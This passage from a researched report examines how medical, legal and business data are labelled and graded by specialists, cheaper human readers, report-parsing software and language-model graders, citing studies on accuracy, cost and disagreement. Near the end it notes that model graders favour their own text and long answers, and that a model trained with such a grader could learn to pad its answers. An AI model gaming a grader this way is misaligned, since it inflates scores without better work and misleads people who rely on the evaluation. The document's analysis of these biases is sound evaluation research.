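| Graders' sensitivity | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Algorithm's sensitivity | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Graders' specificity | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Algorithm's specificity | 95.6% | 93.4% |

An error rate of 3.8% among the agreed images amounts to 760 wrong labels in every 20,000. Only about 12% of the images, roughly 3,000, showed moderate or worse disease, so several hundred errors could change the sensitivity a lot. The algorithm still beat the graders by a wide margin after the correction. Without the correction, a hospital choosing between them would have made the same choice, but would have expected the algorithm to miss 3% of cases when the better estimate was 14%.

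The corrected figures are uncertain too. Sampling error alone means the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from about 3% to 5%. The specialists also found many of the images ambiguous and tended to choose the more serious grade, as suits a screening programme, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements about the boundary between grades. The paper gives two agreement rates for macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina), 87.5% and 99.1%, so the correction for that condition deserves less trust.

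In a smaller project, a 5% audit may find too few errors to be useful. In the example with 1,000 cases and 50 shared mistakes, it would cover 45 of the 900 agreed cases and find two or three mistakes on average, with about a 7% chance of finding none. Reviewing 200 agreed cases would find about 11 mistakes. If the readers' errors were independent, the same review would find only two or three, so it is large enough to tell the two situations apart.

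Another way to find shared mistakes is to add a reader that makes different ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Across 1,741 sections containing claims, the readers agreed 77% of the time, but they agreed on an error in only 6 sections. A language model then flagged 389 more sections, on which the readers had not disagreed. Medical experts reviewed these and the disputed sections, and confirmed about 90% of the model's flags. Measured against the resulting labels, a single initial reader had found only 21% of the errors.

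If the project had kept only the labels the first readers agreed on, the model's precision would have seemed to be 2%. A developer would probably have discarded the model for raising false alarms, even though most of those alarms were right.

The experts' verdicts could also have been wrong, because they read the model's comments before giving their final answers, and a persuasive but incorrect comment could have swayed them. On the 114 sections that two experts reviewed, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05, partly because they marked nearly every section as an error. The model also missed some errors that the first readers had found, so it was useful as an extra reader but not as a replacement.

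Tests of commercial devices often have less protection than this. Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, examined the evidence for 36 approved eye-imaging products. Researchers had used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy, with the following numbers of graders:

| Graders | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29 | 17% |
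| Two | 43 | 26% |
| Three or more | 41 | 25% |
| Not specified | 54 | 32% |

Methods for settling disagreements ranged from voting and discussion to a senior clinician's decision. Some studies with a single grader reviewed only the images on which the grader and the device disagreed. This favours the device, because the review can correct cases where the grader was wrong and the device was right, but can't find mistakes that both made. For example, if the device and the grader are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and give the same wrong answer on 50 of them, a device that is 90% accurate will appear 95% accurate.

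### When to leave a disagreement unsettled

Adjudication assumes that each case has one right answer, but some cases may not. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, discuss methods that treat disagreement as information instead of a problem to minimize. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) distinguishes weak perspectivism, in which researchers collect and study each person's labels, from strong perspectivism, in which they also train and test models on those separate labels.

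Disagreements can be worth keeping because they can reveal something about the case. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) lists subjectivity, ambiguity and conceptual difficulty as possible causes of disagreement besides annotator incompetence. If experienced oncologists disagree about a treatment because the evidence is thin, a single label hides that uncertainty. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently judged 50 lung cancer cases and wrote down their reasons. The researchers deliberately left the disagreements unsettled to learn where specialists' reasoning diverges.

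Settling disagreements can also make a dataset look more certain than it is. *Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) examines a collection of medical texts in which three experts had marked links between drugs and diseases. The published version included only links that at least two experts had marked, so its users couldn't see the many links that only one expert had marked.

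The main objection is that many disagreements are just mistakes. The same study found truly ambiguous sentences, but also expert labels that seemed wrong. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework* also warns that disagreement doesn't always reflect a real difference in perception. Two of Duggan's radiologists overlooked a fracture and accepted it as soon as the third pointed it out, so they had missed it rather than interpreted the image differently. Recording their two-to-one split as a range of expert opinion would preserve the mistake and teach a model that the fracture was doubtful.

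A project should save each expert's first answer, made before any discussion, together with the reasons and the final verdict. Storage costs almost nothing, and the labels can still be settled later. The first answers are also needed to estimate how often experts err, because their labels are no longer independent after a discussion. If a short discussion reveals that an expert missed something, the project can correct the label. If the experts understand one another's reasons and still disagree, it can mark the case as contested and score it separately, so that a model that sides with two of five oncologists doesn't lose points as if it had made an obvious mistake.

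## How well do cheaper people and software label in place of specialists?

Discussion and senior review can settle disputes, but they use more expert time on cases that experts have already read. A project can save far more expert time if proxy labelers, either people or programs, do most of the reading. This is easiest when the labeler only has to choose from fixed categories, such as whether or not a lung has collapsed, and harder for open-ended answers such as written medical advice.

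### Students, radiographers and junior doctors

Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2023), in *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, asked six people with different training to label 200 reports from a Copenhagen hospital. The six worked from the text alone and marked every finding that a report confirmed or ruled out. Three radiologists with 14 to more than 30 years of training labelled the same reports, and the 798 labels that at least two of them chose became the reference standard.

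In the table, "correlation" is the Matthews correlation coefficient for findings that a report confirmed. It behaves much like Cohen's kappa. "Matched" counts labels that fit the reference standard, including broader or narrower names for the same finding. "Extra" counts labels that don't fit anything in the standard.

| Reader | Correlation | Matched, of 798 | Extra | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
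| Radiologist, 6 years' experience | 0.77 | 766 | 201 | 98 |
| Radiologist, 2 years | 0.71 | 740 | 210 | 76 |
| Medical student, final year | 0.71 | 741 | 205 | 146 |
| Radiographer, 3 years | 0.65 | 710 | 203 | 135 |
| Physician from another specialty | 0.64 | 665 | 209 | 99 |
| Radiographer, 15 years | 0.57 | 589 | 234 | 232 |

The student did as well as the junior radiologist, and the radiographer with 15 years' experience was slower and less accurate than the one with three. Li and colleagues suggest that people still in training adapt more easily to an unfamiliar task, while experienced staff look for what usually matters in their own jobs. That is plausible, but each group had only one person, so the student may have been unusually careful.

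All six readers did better on findings that a report ruled out. The student's correlation was 0.88 for those, compared with 0.71 for confirmed findings. Radiologists tend to write plainly when a finding is absent and more vaguely when they think they see one.

The senior radiologists took 135 seconds per report, slightly less than the student, so hiring the student saves money only through lower pay. Li and colleagues also tested a vote among the five readers other than the most experienced radiologist, keeping any label that three of them chose. The vote matched 723 labels, fewer than the student alone, and cut the extra labels to 162. The five readers spent over 11 minutes in total on each report, five times as long as one senior radiologist, so their vote is cheaper only if their average pay is less than a fifth of the radiologist's.

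### A trained crowd

In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a phone app on which anyone can compete for cash prizes by labelling medical images. (This is a different Duggan from the one who led the X-ray panel study.) Users sorted short lung ultrasound clips by whether B-lines, bright streaks that suggest lung congestion, were absent, separate or merged.

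Six experts labelled 195 clips to train the crowd and 198 to test it. Users saw the correct answer after each training clip. The program discarded the opinions of anyone who had agreed with the experts on fewer than 80% of their last 50 graded clips, then took a majority vote of the rest. Only 114 of the 426 users passed this filter, and about half of those reported some medical experience, so the final labels came from a semi-skilled group.

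The table shows how often the crowd and the average expert matched the majority of the six experts.

| Clip type | Test clips | Average expert | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate B-lines | 36 | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All | 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |

The overall difference could be due to chance, and it depends heavily on the 138 normal clips. If the three types had been equally common, the crowd would have scored 76.1% and the average expert 78.2%. But that comparison favors the experts, because each expert's own vote helped set the reference standard. When the team scored each expert against the other five, still weighting the types equally, the crowd led by 76.9% to 71.2%.

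Even this doesn't put the crowd ahead of experts as a group, because it compares the crowd's vote with a single expert, and a vote of several experts would also be better than one. The crowd's label for each test clip combined about 41 opinions on average, though seven would have been nearly as good. The crowd seems good at identifying normal clips, but it missed half of the separate B-lines, the subtler sign of disease.

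The prizes came to $1,100, or 46 cents for each of the 2,384 clips in the collection, not counting any fee for the app. But the study saved little expert time. The six experts spent about 10 hours in total on the training and test clips, and one expert working at the same pace could have labelled the entire collection in about the same time. The arrangement makes more sense for 100,000 clips, since the expert work doesn't have to grow with the collection. At least one author is affiliated with Centaur Labs, which makes the app, so an independent test would be useful.

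### How software turns a report into a label

Most hospital X-rays already come with a radiologist's written report. A program that reads the reports can label the images without taking more of radiologists' time. Google labelled most of the training images in its chest X-ray study this way.

Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2024), in *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler*, adapted one of the best-known programs, the CheXpert labeler, to German. It works in three steps:

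1. Search the report for phrases that name a finding. For a collapsed lung, the list includes "pneumothorax" and "pleural dehiscence".
2. Use the surrounding words to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain.
3. Combine all the mentions of a finding into one label.

If a report reads "Small pneumothorax on the left. No effusion. Pneumonia unlikely", the program marks pneumothorax as positive, effusion as negative and pneumonia as uncertain. In the German version, one positive mention outweighs any number of negative or uncertain ones. The program looks for negating or hedging words within 15 words of each mention. It also needed extra phrase lists for statements such as "regular heart size", which rule out a finding without using a word like "no".

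The program labels 100 reports in about two seconds. Wollek and colleagues compared its labels with a radiology resident's. Its F1 score varied by finding, from 0.80 to 0.995 for detecting mentions, 0.62 to 0.98 for recognising negative mentions and 0.35 to 0.73 for recognising uncertain ones.

Fixed rules struggle with unusual wording, so later programs learn from examples. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) outlines how these programs developed. CheXbert trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on labels from both rules and experts. CheX-GPT used a large language model to label reports, then trained a small BERT model to reproduce those labels. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used the same approach to increase the number of findings labeled from 13 to 76.

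Small models are useful because privacy rules may stop a hospital from sending reports to an outside company, and running a large model on site takes expensive hardware. MAPLEZ, a large labeler, needs about 150 gigabytes of graphics memory. ChestPheNoT uses much smaller models and outputs the phrase that supports each label, so a person can check the label by reading a few words.

### Current language models as report readers

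*Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT Dataset* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities. Its 439,812 labels matched the public dataset's existing ones 96.4% of the time. A radiologist reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.

If those 97 are typical, the existing labels contain about 11,700 mistakes that GPT-5.4 avoided, and GPT-5.4 made at most 4,100 that the existing labels avoided. Comparing the two sets can't reveal mistakes they share, so Yamagishi also compared several language models' labels with a radiologist's for 100 randomly chosen reports. A majority vote of the models did best.

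Agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy when no expert has checked any of the labels. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven models on chest X-ray reports and found that most of their remaining disagreements came from different names for the same finding. The paper says this result doesn't establish how accurate the labels are, and describes them as weak supervision, meaning cheap training labels that may be wrong.

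Kreutzer and colleagues used a language model to read limb X-ray reports, and it made few mistakes. They note that older rule-based programs get up to 10% of labels wrong. With the best current models, misreading the report is probably no longer the main problem.

### When the report is a poor guide to the image

Even a program that understands every report perfectly will mislabel some images, because radiologists write for the doctor treating the patient and may leave out what that doctor already knows. If a patient has had fluid around the lungs for weeks, today's report may mention only a newly inserted feeding tube.

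Reports also refer to earlier scans. A report that reads "No change since yesterday" doesn't name any finding, even if yesterday's X-ray showed a collapsed lung, so the CheXpert labeler would mark it "no finding".

Hedged radiology reports cause a different problem. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms and other tests, so a radiologist who sees a cloudy patch may write only that pneumonia is possible. Software can record that doubt accurately, but the training label must still be positive, negative or uncertain. Li and colleagues recommend labels that describe what is visible, such as "infiltrate", over labels that interpret it, such as "pneumonia".

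These problems and plain misreading affect widely used data. Text software labelled 5,302 X-rays in the public ChestX-ray14 collection as showing a pneumothorax. According to *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, some of them don't show one, so two emergency physicians looked through the images to collect 1,000 real cases.

### Does the difference matter for training?

Hallinan, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Pneumothorax with Deep Learning Models*, tested this by training three kinds of neural network on the same image collection, once with the software's labels and once with new labels from four radiologists. Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time* describes the design. The radiologists marked 5,138 images as positive, close to the software's 5,302, though the two sets of positives may contain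 different images.

All three networks had a significantly higher AUC on the collection's own images when trained on the radiologists' labels than on software labels. The team also tested them on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore, where the advantage of the radiologists' labels was especially clear. The performance of the networks trained on software labels dropped markedly there, possibly because they had learned patterns in how the original hospital's radiologists wrote reports, which would not help elsewhere. The result covers only one finding and one outside hospital. Hallinan and colleagues still judged the performance with software labels reasonable, given how much less those labels cost.

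Wollek and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 6,434 X-rays from their own hospital. These are the AUCs for detecting a pneumothorax:

- trained on publicly available data: 0.728
- trained on the hospital's images with labels from its reports: 0.858
- trained on the hospital's images with labels from people who had seen the images: 0.934

A hospital without money for manual labels would therefore do much better running software on its own reports than relying on public data. The AUC gap of 0.076 between the last two figures is harder to explain. The software's labels had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 99.1%, so only about 50 of the 6,434 were wrong, and so few errors seem unlikely to lower the AUC that much. Chance or some other difference in training may account for part of the gap.

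### Random and systematic errors

The effect of wrong labels depends on how many there are and whether the errors are random or systematic. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* distinguishes random label noise, which mainly increases the amount of data a model needs, from systematic errors such as consistent overdiagnosis.

When labeling errors are random, more data lets the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose labelers are wrong on 30% of scans, at random, and a model has to learn what a small pneumothorax looks like. If the training data includes five scans that show one, there is a 16% chance that most of them have the wrong label. With 51 scans, the chance is about 0.1%.

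Now suppose that software marks a pneumothorax as absent whenever the report says only "unchanged", which radiologists write for 90% of patients whose collapsed lung already has a drain. The software will label about 90 of 100 such scans "healthy", or about 9,000 of 10,000. More data only makes a model trained on these labels more confident that a collapsed lung with a drain is healthy. A test set labeled by the same software would not reveal the mistake.

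Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, appear to contradict this. They added errors to the labels of 1,000 children's chest X-rays, either in both directions or in only one, such as marking some pneumonia cases as healthy. The errors lowered the AUC by up to 14 percentage points, and the direction made no significant difference.

However, Hibi and colleagues chose which images to mislabel at random, even when all the errors went in one direction. If a random 20% of pneumonia cases are labelled "healthy", a model may give pneumonia cases lower scores but still rank them above healthy ones, and the AUC depends only on that ranking. In the drain example, the errors depend on what the image shows, so the model can learn to reproduce them.

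Hibi and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, which penalised the model during training for giving different answers to two randomly flipped copies of the same image. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual wrong labels. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.84 with the penalty, compared with 0.65 to 0.79 without it. They consider it nearly impossible for changes in training to correct a bias that all the readers share, so they recommend having readers agree on labels for a small sample and testing the model on those.

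A single correction can fix many systematic errors. In Yamagishi's CT dataset, a radiologist reviewed 99 disagreements between GPT-5.4 and the old labels about enlarged lymph nodes, and sided with GPT-5.4 on 91. When the result is that one-sided, a project could replace the old labels in every disputed case of this kind without paying a radiologist to read them all.

### Flagging likely errors for correction

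A specialist who checks cheap labels at random will spend most of the time confirming correct ones. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the wrong ones first. One language model labels every case, and a second model, or the same one with new instructions, estimates the chance that each label is wrong. People then correct the cases with the highest estimates, up to a fixed budget.

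Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to label six datasets with known answers. They then trained smaller models on GPT-4o's uncorrected labels, on partly corrected labels, and on human labels for every case. The table gives the smaller models' accuracy with the better of the paper's two recommended training methods.

| Task | Share people reviewed | GPT-4o's labels only | After correction | Human labels only |
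|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 9.6% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| Everyday objects | 11.5% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| Emotion in tweets | 18.0% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Clothing | 21.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| Questions about medical scans | 30.2% | 61.0% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Irony in tweets | 33.8% | 60.7% | 68.5% | 70.2% |

The advertised saving of up to 90% comes from the car models. On medical scans, people still reviewed 30% of the cases, but the final model was almost as accurate as one trained entirely on human labels.

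A new project might not do as well. Lin and colleagues set each review budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate, which they could calculate because they already had human labels for every example. A hospital would have to estimate that rate from a small expert-labelled sample. Lin and colleagues also treated the human labels as correct, so their experiments don't show what happens when the specialists make mistakes too.

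The second model usually worked best when it was different from the one that had labelled the cases. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small set of human labels, then using the best as the labeller and the second best as the checker. This may reduce shared mistakes, but any that remain will still escape review.

How training uses the corrections also matters. One method picks cases for review at random, with better odds for suspicious ones, and gives more weight to corrections of cases that were unlikely to be picked. A correction to a case with a 1% chance of review counts a hundred times, which can make training unstable. On the car models, this method reached only 11.5% accuracy, while reviewing the most suspicious cases reached 86.0%.

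Disagreement within a crowd can also show which labels need checking. When at least 80% of the ultrasound crowd's opinions agreed, the crowd's label matched the experts' majority 96% of the time. Duggan, Jin and colleagues suggest accepting such labels and sending experts only the cases that divide the crowd.

### Giving specialists only the hard part

When a case is flagged, the specialist still has to label all of it. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (Gandhi and Strubell, 2026) proposes splitting each case into smaller tasks and giving each task to the cheapest person or program that can do it well.

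One of Gandhi and Strubell's examples is marking technical terms in biomedical articles. Normally, an annotator selects a term's exact words and chooses its type. They instead have a person mark roughly where the term is and choose its type, while a program works out where the term begins and ends. The program learned this from as few as 100 to 200 example sentences. A 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible stretches of text but only about 600 characters to click on, so the person has far fewer options.

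They also found that marking every mention of a person or thing was almost twice as fast as marking the mentions and working out which ones referred to the same thing. These timings come from their own earlier studies. They seem more convincing than the counts of possible answers, because annotators don't consider all 5,050 stretches of text one by one.

Splitting a task too finely can waste time. Gandhi and Strubell estimate the mental effort of a task from the number of new items to find, the number of possible answers, the amount of text to read and the number of categories to keep in mind. Smaller tasks usually have fewer possible answers, but people may have to read the same text several times. If a passage has 50 terms and each could be one of 10 types, asking about each type separately turns 50 choices into 500 yes-or-no questions.

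The same approach could work for radiology reports, although none of these studies tested it. A student or program could find each mention of a disease and label the clear cases, leaving the radiologist to read only the hedged sentences. The radiologist would never see a mention that the first reader missed, so the first reader should include doubtful ones. The medical student in Copenhagen would have suited this role, because the student missed only 57 of the 798 reference labels and added 205 that a radiologist could delete.

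## Can language models grade open-ended medical and legal work for the experts?

A radiologist can delete a wrong label from a list in seconds, but judging a page of advice to a patient takes much longer because no list of categories covers everything the advice might say. Two doctors can also write good answers that share almost no sentences.

A rubric breaks that judgement into smaller ones by listing written criteria, often with points, for grading an open-ended answer. If a patient reports chest pain, an answer might gain 8 points for telling them to call an ambulance and lose 9 for recommending a dangerous dose. The specialist writes the list once per question. A model grader, a language model that scores other systems' work in place of a person, then applies it to every answer.

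### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose a doctor takes 3 hours to write a rubric and 15 minutes to grade one answer by hand. Writing the rubric then takes as long as grading 12 answers (180 / 15), so it saves the doctor time only if there are more than 12 answers to grade, not counting the time needed to check the grader.

Checking the grader by hand delays the break-even point. If three doctors also grade one answer in ten, each answer takes an average of 4.5 minutes of their time (0.1 × 3 × 15). The grader then saves 10.5 minutes per answer and recovers the time spent on the rubric at the 18th answer.

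When answers are long, experts recover the time they spend writing after fewer answers. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) report in *EuroExec* that an expert took about 5 hours to evaluate six answers to a business question, or 50 minutes each. At that speed, an expert would recover 3 hours of writing by the fourth answer.

The benefit depends on how often each question is reused. A benchmark that puts the same questions to 24 models easily passes the break-even point, but a hospital that wants a verdict on a single answer would do better to ask a doctor.

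### How closely a grader matches physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations were synthetic, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

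Physicians wrote most of the criteria, each for a single conversation. Physicians also agreed on 34 others, called consensus criteria, that apply to many conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader, GPT-4.1, takes the conversation, the answer and one criterion as input and outputs whether the answer meets that criterion.

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians make the same decisions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 grades, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 pairings of an answer with a criterion. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a useless grader that always answered "met" would agree with them just as often. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Always answering "met" gives about 0.44, and answering "met" at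 random 77% of the time gives 0.50.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with one another scored 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of the pairings and got 0.707, so the result seems reproducible.

The grader matches physicians about as well as they match one another, but that is a low standard. Exactly two physicians judged almost every pairing, and they disagreed on 22.5% of pairings. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is only about 0.36.

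The test also covered only the 34 consensus criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were each specific to a single conversation. Those criteria may well be more technical than the consensus criteria, and the physicians' grades don't show how accurately GPT-4.1 applies them.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of the disagreement. Strict and lenient physicians explained little of it, and discarding the grades of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more:

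- conversation ambiguous or missing needed context: physicians split on 28.0% of pairings
- medicine itself uncertain, but nothing missing: 13.4%
- neither: 13.2%

A project can reduce disagreement by adding missing information to the question before paying for second opinions. But whether the question lacked information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain.

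Several benchmarks from 2026 follow the same design, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two of them. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, replaces the mixed conversations with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help, each with its own physician-written rubric. In PhysicianBench, AI agents work in a simulated hospital record system. Programs check whether an agent changed the record correctly, and rubrics cover only the reasoning and documentation.

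*ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions each. One group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45, all more senior. Their agreement was substantial but uneven, which suggests that junior doctors could do some of the checking once a rubric exists. The benchmark's model grader had an average macro-F1 of 0.826.

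*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.4% agreement between its grader and trained annotators on 3,864 decisions. The stated margin of error is under 1 point, but the decisions came from 216 sessions and probably weren't independent. All the answers came from one model, so the grader may do worse on another model's answers.

### Criteria for questions without one right answer

Two careful lawyers can reach different conclusions from the same facts. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such disagreement in a benchmark of 850 questions on Chinese law with about 12,500 criteria. The questions ask a model to get missing facts from a client, analyse a case, or draft a court document.

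Shi and colleagues recruited 39 legal experts, practising lawyers and doctoral students who had passed China's national qualifying examination. The 17 whose work best met the team's requirements led the validation. Each question took about three hours, for a total of about 2,550 hours. The team put the labour cost at over 100 yuan per question, which could be as little as $5 an hour, a hundredth of the rate assumed for CUAD.

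They gave up redundant labelling because legal questions seldom have a single correct answer. If three lawyers offer three sound arguments, a majority vote has nothing to count. The experts worked in sequence instead:

1. One expert drafted the case and a reference answer, with reasons for each step.
2. A second expert reviewed the draft blind and looked for logical inconsistencies.
3. Senior experts settled any remaining disputes.
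4. Professors from two universities audited a random 20% of the finished cases.

This uses the second expert's time for criticism instead of an independent opinion. That is probably a better use of that time when the aim is a sound rubric, but it doesn't show how much the criteria would have differed if another lawyer had written them. Shi and colleagues describe the audit's results as positive but don't give an error rate.

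In one example, a grader without a rubric gave an answer about a couple's "fake divorce" 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the same answer got 49, because it left out the couple's motive for divorcing and some of the relevant statutes. For some questions, reasoning earns points only if its steps are in the right order. In a dispute over cryptocurrency-mining machines, one model's answer discussed breach of contract without first establishing whether the contract was valid, so the later reasoning had no legal basis.

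To choose a grader, the team sampled at least 10% of the questions in each area and had three experts score each answer. The table shows how closely each candidate grader's scores correlated with the experts'.

| Candidate grader | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

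The team chose Gemini. Each expert's scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the average of the three experts. Gemini came close to that range on two tasks but fell short on drafting. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's own score is part of the average.

Correlation also doesn't show whether a grader is too harsh. A grader that scored every answer 10 points lower than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but every published score would be 10 points too low.

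### Can a grader agree with experts better than they agree with each other?

Arnal and colleagues tested this on business tasks, where good answers also vary. They had 47 experts write 413 questions from their own experience, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements. Two experts independently evaluated the answers of six models, using the checklist, a general rubric scored from 1 to 5, and a ranking by preference. This took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not made by any of the five companies behind the six models, then evaluated the answers in the same way.

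The table gives Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Ranking taken from | Expert and expert | AI judge and one expert | AI judge and experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| General rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Excluding ties, two experts agreed on which they preferred in about 67% of pairs, and the judge agreed with an expert in about 74%. But the judge exaggerated the differences between models. On the general rubric, the experts gave the best model 4.14 and the worst 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72.

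Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's higher correlation comes only from this exaggeration, and that human evaluation remains unmatched. But tau depends only on order, so stretching the scores would leave it unchanged. The correlation may instead be higher because the judge ranked much the same models at the top in question after question. Those rankings would fit the experts' average opinion well even if the judge were poor at assessing individual answers.

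The judge's average scores ranked all six models in the same order as the experts' did. A company that only wanted to know which model was best could have used the judge and saved the 4,000 hours. Even human graders would typically have needed only about 100 questions, or roughly 1,000 hours, to separate each model from the next. A company deciding whether an answer is good enough to use has more reason to pay for experts, because the scores themselves differed. GPT-5.5 met 58.4% of the checklist requirements by the experts' grading and 51.1% by the judge's.

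The experts' answers passed on 92.4% of 33 questions, while the best model passed on 56.9% of the full set. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the people who wrote those answers had also written the checklists. The blind rankings are better evidence, and they placed the human answer first 74% of the time.

### How much can a check of 18 reports establish?

Most projects don't have thousands of hours for checking. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Prognostic Prediction in Cervical Cancer*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write MRI reports for 82 patients. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each one with the radiologist's original report, using a 14-item rubric that covered features such as the tumour's size and spread. The average score was 68.8%.

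Two senior radiologists then graded 18 of the 82 pairs of reports without seeing Claude's scores, and discussed their differences afterwards. Gu and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is lower when one grader is consistently harsher than another.

| Comparison | Intraclass correlation | 95% interval | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist and the other | 0.743 | 0.299 to 0.918 | 4.4 points |
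| Claude and the radiologists' consensus | 0.283 | 0.077 to 0.496 | 15.9 points |

Claude graded more harshly than the radiologists in the check, giving the 18 reports 64.8% on average compared with their 80.7%. The gap between those averages equals the average absolute difference per report, so Claude must have scored essentially every report lower. If the same gap held for all 82 reports, the radiologists would have given them about 85% on average, compared with Claude's 68.8%.

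Most other questions need more than 18 reports. The first interval runs from poor agreement to excellent, so it is little help in judging how consistent radiologists are. Claude and the radiologists had a weighted kappa of 0.90 on whether the tumour had spread into the tissue beside the womb, but only 10 of the 18 reports counted towards that figure.

Small checks are also bad at finding rare, serious mistakes. If a grader badly misjudges one report in 20, a random sample of 18 reports has a 40% chance of including none of the misjudged ones. Even if the check finds no errors in those 18, the true error rate could still be 15%.

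A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem that the radiologists, like Claude, compared two texts without looking at the scans again. If the original report was wrong, both the radiologists and Claude would mark down a correct AI report.

Claude's harshness may not be unusual. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians were more willing than the model graders to give credit for good content. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians, measured by the AC1 coefficient, was 0.920 on criteria that penalise faults but only 0.768 on those that reward good content. A steady bias like this is relatively easy to correct with a random sample of expert grades.

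### Longer answers and familiar prose

Model graders can favour long answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Rubrics can also reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention something that earns points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, 70% of the rubric criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid. A model trained with such a grader could learn to pad its answers.

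One remedy is to deduct points for length. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character answer loses about 9 points. This discourages padding, but it also penalises answers that have to be long to cover a patient's complicated history. Shi and colleagues instead told every model to keep its court documents between 2,500 and 3,000 characters. That removes most of the advantage of longer answers without a deduction, but it only works when the right length is known in advance.

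Graders may also prefer writing like their own. Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Arnal and colleagues, found that language models recognise and favour text they generated themselves. HealthBench ran this risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 and o3 beat physicians' written answers, but GPT-4.1 was the grader. Gemini likewise graded its own answers in PLawBench. Its fourth place among 24 models doesn't rule out favouritism, because a neutral grader might have ranked it lower.

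The usual remedy is to use a grader from another company. Arnal and colleagues used DeepSeek and Gu and colleagues used Claude, but neither group measured how much bias this removed. Claude also had a 16-point gap with the radiologists, so a grader from another company isn't necessarily accurate. *MedRealMM* used several graders and found that they agreed with physicians about as well as with one another. This makes it less likely that one model's bias decided the results, although the graders could still share a bias.

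### What the criteria leave out

A doctor reading an answer may notice a dangerous sentence that the rubric doesn't cover, but a grader that checks only the rubric's items will miss it.

Shi and colleagues added general penalties to their consultation rubrics for this reason. An answer that suggests backdating a contract or forging chat records loses all its points, however many case-specific criteria it meets. General penalties can't cover every unforeseen mistake, but they keep answers with the worst kinds of mistakes from scoring well.

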